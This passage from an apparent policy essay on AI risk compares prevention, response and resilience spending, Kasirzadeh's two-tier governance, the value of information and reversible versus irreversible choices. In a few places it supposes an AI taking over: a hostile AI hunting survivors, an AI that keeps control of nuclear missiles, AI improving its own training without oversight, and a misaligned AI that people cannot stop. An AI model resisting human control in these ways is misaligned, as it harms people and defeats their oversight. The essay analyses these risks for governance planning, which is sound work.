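As in Carlsmith's chain, halving any one factor halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare how many times they could halve each factor rather than how many percentage points they could remove. Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, so p is 1%. Taking 5 percentage points off g lowers p only to 0.9%, but taking 5 off e halves e and so lowers p to 0.5%.

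Each further halving of the same factor usually costs more. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $10 million, the second $20 million and the third $40 million. A government that spends $70 million on a single layer cuts p to an eighth of its original value. Spread over all three layers, the same money buys five halvings, which cut p to a thirty-second. A government with only $10 million can buy just one halving, in one layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually cover all three layers.

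The exception is a layer that nobody can do much to improve. A large asteroid strike does global damage almost at once, so it makes more sense to fund asteroid deflection and secure food supplies than an emergency response. A hostile AI could seek out survivors and anticipate their plans, which would make shelters and food stores a poor defence. Someone worried about AI takeover should therefore put more effort into prevention and early response.

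Broad disruption may need a different division of effort. Many people can contribute to a harm without noticing it, as happened with asbestos, or notice it and continue because they would lose too much by stopping alone. Better research helps people recognise the damage, and agreements help them stop together. Harm that grows in many steps also leaves more chances to respond, unless it is hard to recognise or weakens cooperation. Both are true of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040.

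Disruption can also weaken several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, and give the example of a regional war that makes global cooperation harder. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Flights diverted after a terrorist attack at another airport had crowded the taxiways, so pilots couldn't use the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. If a loss of public trust raised c, g and e by a fifth each, p would rise by 73%. Even someone who fears only takeover therefore has a reason to prevent disruption that is much less severe than a catastrophe.

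The formula can't settle the choice between Restrict and Resilience. It covers only extinction, so it leaves out a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control. It also divides effort within one risk, not between risks, and ignores how layers can interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and point out that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. Restrictions on AI could similarly prevent a takeover but leave a country's hospitals dependent on two suppliers.

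### Kasirzadeh's two tiers

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to nuclear nonproliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. Her network of sector monitors would watch for accumulative risk. Her tiered framework combines both approaches and relies on existing regulators where possible.

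The framework settles who should watch for what. An international agency can inspect large training runs while a banking regulator tracks automated trading, and each can warn the other.

Kasirzadeh doesn't resolve the dispute over access. Suppose the central agency wants to license only three companies, while the health and banking monitors report that their sectors already depend too heavily on those three. She lists what each side wants but doesn't explain whose judgement should prevail.

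Governments could add a rule for such conflicts. For example, the rule could let the central agency restrict a model immediately, but end the restriction after a year unless the sector monitors confirmed that dependence on the licensed companies had stayed below an agreed limit. Setting the limit would be difficult because, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges, researchers still need methods for calculating how smaller risks combine.

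### What is it worth to find out?

If q is 50%, a government that chooses Mixed faces a 7% risk. If it could first learn which danger was greater, it would choose Restrict in one case and Resilience in the other, and its average risk would be 4.5%. Perfect information would therefore reduce the average risk by 2.5 percentage points. A study that identifies the greater danger 80% of the time would reduce it by 0.8 points. A study that is right 65% of the time would not reduce it at all, because the government would choose Mixed whatever the result.

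Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. They say strikingly little is known about how criminals and terrorists use AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. They recommend more research on such questions, rules requiring companies to disclose how people use AI and how it fails, and clearer guidance from officials about what evidence would help them decide.

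They would also have officials consider how much they could learn from each policy. For example, open models let more researchers study AI's risks, while a company that keeps its model on its own computers can more easily observe misuse. Open and restricted access each have an advantage for gathering evidence, so that goal doesn't by itself settle who should have access.

They also suggest that researchers with opposing worldviews work together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Even if such a project changes nobody's mind, it can help the two sides agree on what future evidence should change their views. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever remove all the differences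 between worldviews.

A single estimate of the risk can hide how much there is to learn. A health economist asked 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk to estimate each step in a chain like Carlsmith's, ending with an out-of-control AI permanently disempowering humanity. Their answers implied a risk of 18.7% when uncertainty about the individual steps was ignored. The economist ran 5,000 simulations, each using one randomly chosen person's answer for every step. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean of the odds, an average that very low results pull down sharply, corresponded to a risk of 1.6%.

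Low results are common because one low estimate reduces the whole product, and no high estimate can make up for it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final step at 100% doesn't raise it.

Expected value depends on the ordinary average of the risk, which was about 9.6% in the simulations, so basing policy on the 1.6% figure would be a mistake. If nine in ten possible worlds have a 1% risk and the rest have a 60% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 6.9%, even though most of the worlds are fairly safe.

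Even that figure may be too low, because the simulations mix answers from people with very different outlooks. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each a 99% chance. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, but a simulation that mixes their answers will usually produce a total neither of them believes. When the economist instead multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the ordinary average was 17.3%.

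The survey is more useful as a guide to research. Its most informative question for separating safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether people could stop a misaligned AI that had gained substantial resources. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two. A funder could learn more from studying that question than from another estimate of the total risk. But evidence that people could stop such an AI would not show that gradual disempowerment was unlikely, so a government would need separate evidence about that danger.

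### Observations that should shift the portfolio

Governments can decide in advance which observations would make them change their priorities. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is developing like earlier technologies or breaking from their pattern. The tests don't distinguish takeover from disruption, but each suggests a change of policy. The table also includes two observations directly relevant to access.

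| Observation | How effort should shift |
|---|---|
| Simple trends stop predicting what new AI systems can do | Towards plans that don't depend on a forecast |
| AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight | Towards limits on development, because takeover becomes more urgent |
| Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it | Towards slower release of new systems |
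| Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress | Towards society's defences, because chip controls lose their effect |
| Jobs, schools and laws can't adapt and fall behind within months | Towards protecting institutions and people's influence over them |
| A restricted capability appears in models anyone can download | Towards defences against that capability |
| Governments can no longer function without a few AI companies | Away from restrictions that protect those companies' position |

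The tests won't always give a clear answer. For example, OpenAI's late warning about the Medicare breach suggests that oversight was failing, but Australia's fairly quick response suggests that its institutions could still adapt.

The size of the shift depends on how much more likely the observation is under one danger than under the other. Suppose q starts at 50%. An observation that is twice as likely when takeover is the main danger raises q to 67%, so Mixed is still the best policy in the example. If the observation is three times as likely, q rises to 75% and the government should switch to Restrict. Officials who write down these judgements beforehand will find it harder to explain away evidence they dislike.

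### Actions that close options

Evidence is useful only if people can still change course when it arrives. Suppose q is 50%, a fifth of the risk falls in the next two years, and the government then learns for certain which danger is greater. If it then adopts the better policy, its total risk is about 5% if it started with Mixed and about 5.4% if it started with Restrict. If it commits permanently to Mixed at the start, the risk is 7%. In this example, keeping the ability to switch matters more than starting with the best policy.

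Makrehchi calls irreversible dangers from AI, such as runaway automation, "one-way doors". Deliberate decisions, such as releasing an open model or dismissing a hospital's doctors, can be one-way doors too. If a government gives an AI control of its nuclear missiles, the AI might be able to stop anyone from taking that control back. Governments can end a research grant, an audit requirement or a short-term limit on access much more easily.

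This difference is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop future releases but could do nothing about the copies people already had. Officials who are unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore have some reason to prefer a short delay to an open release.

However, some restrictions look reversible but are hard to reverse in practice. A two-year restriction might give five companies enough money and influence to get it renewed, and an agency created to enforce it might resist being closed. Early rules can also lock in categories that fit badly. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating all AI in insurance as high-risk, because the AI might decide whether to pay a claim or only read the text on a scanned form. An expiry date helps if legislators have to vote to keep the rule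 and will have independent evidence about its effects.

Doing nothing can also close options, since inspections become harder as training gets cheaper. A government unsure whether it will want to limit training runs could start by requiring owners to register large data centres and advanced chips. Companies could still build what they liked, and if the government later set a limit, inspectors would know where to look.
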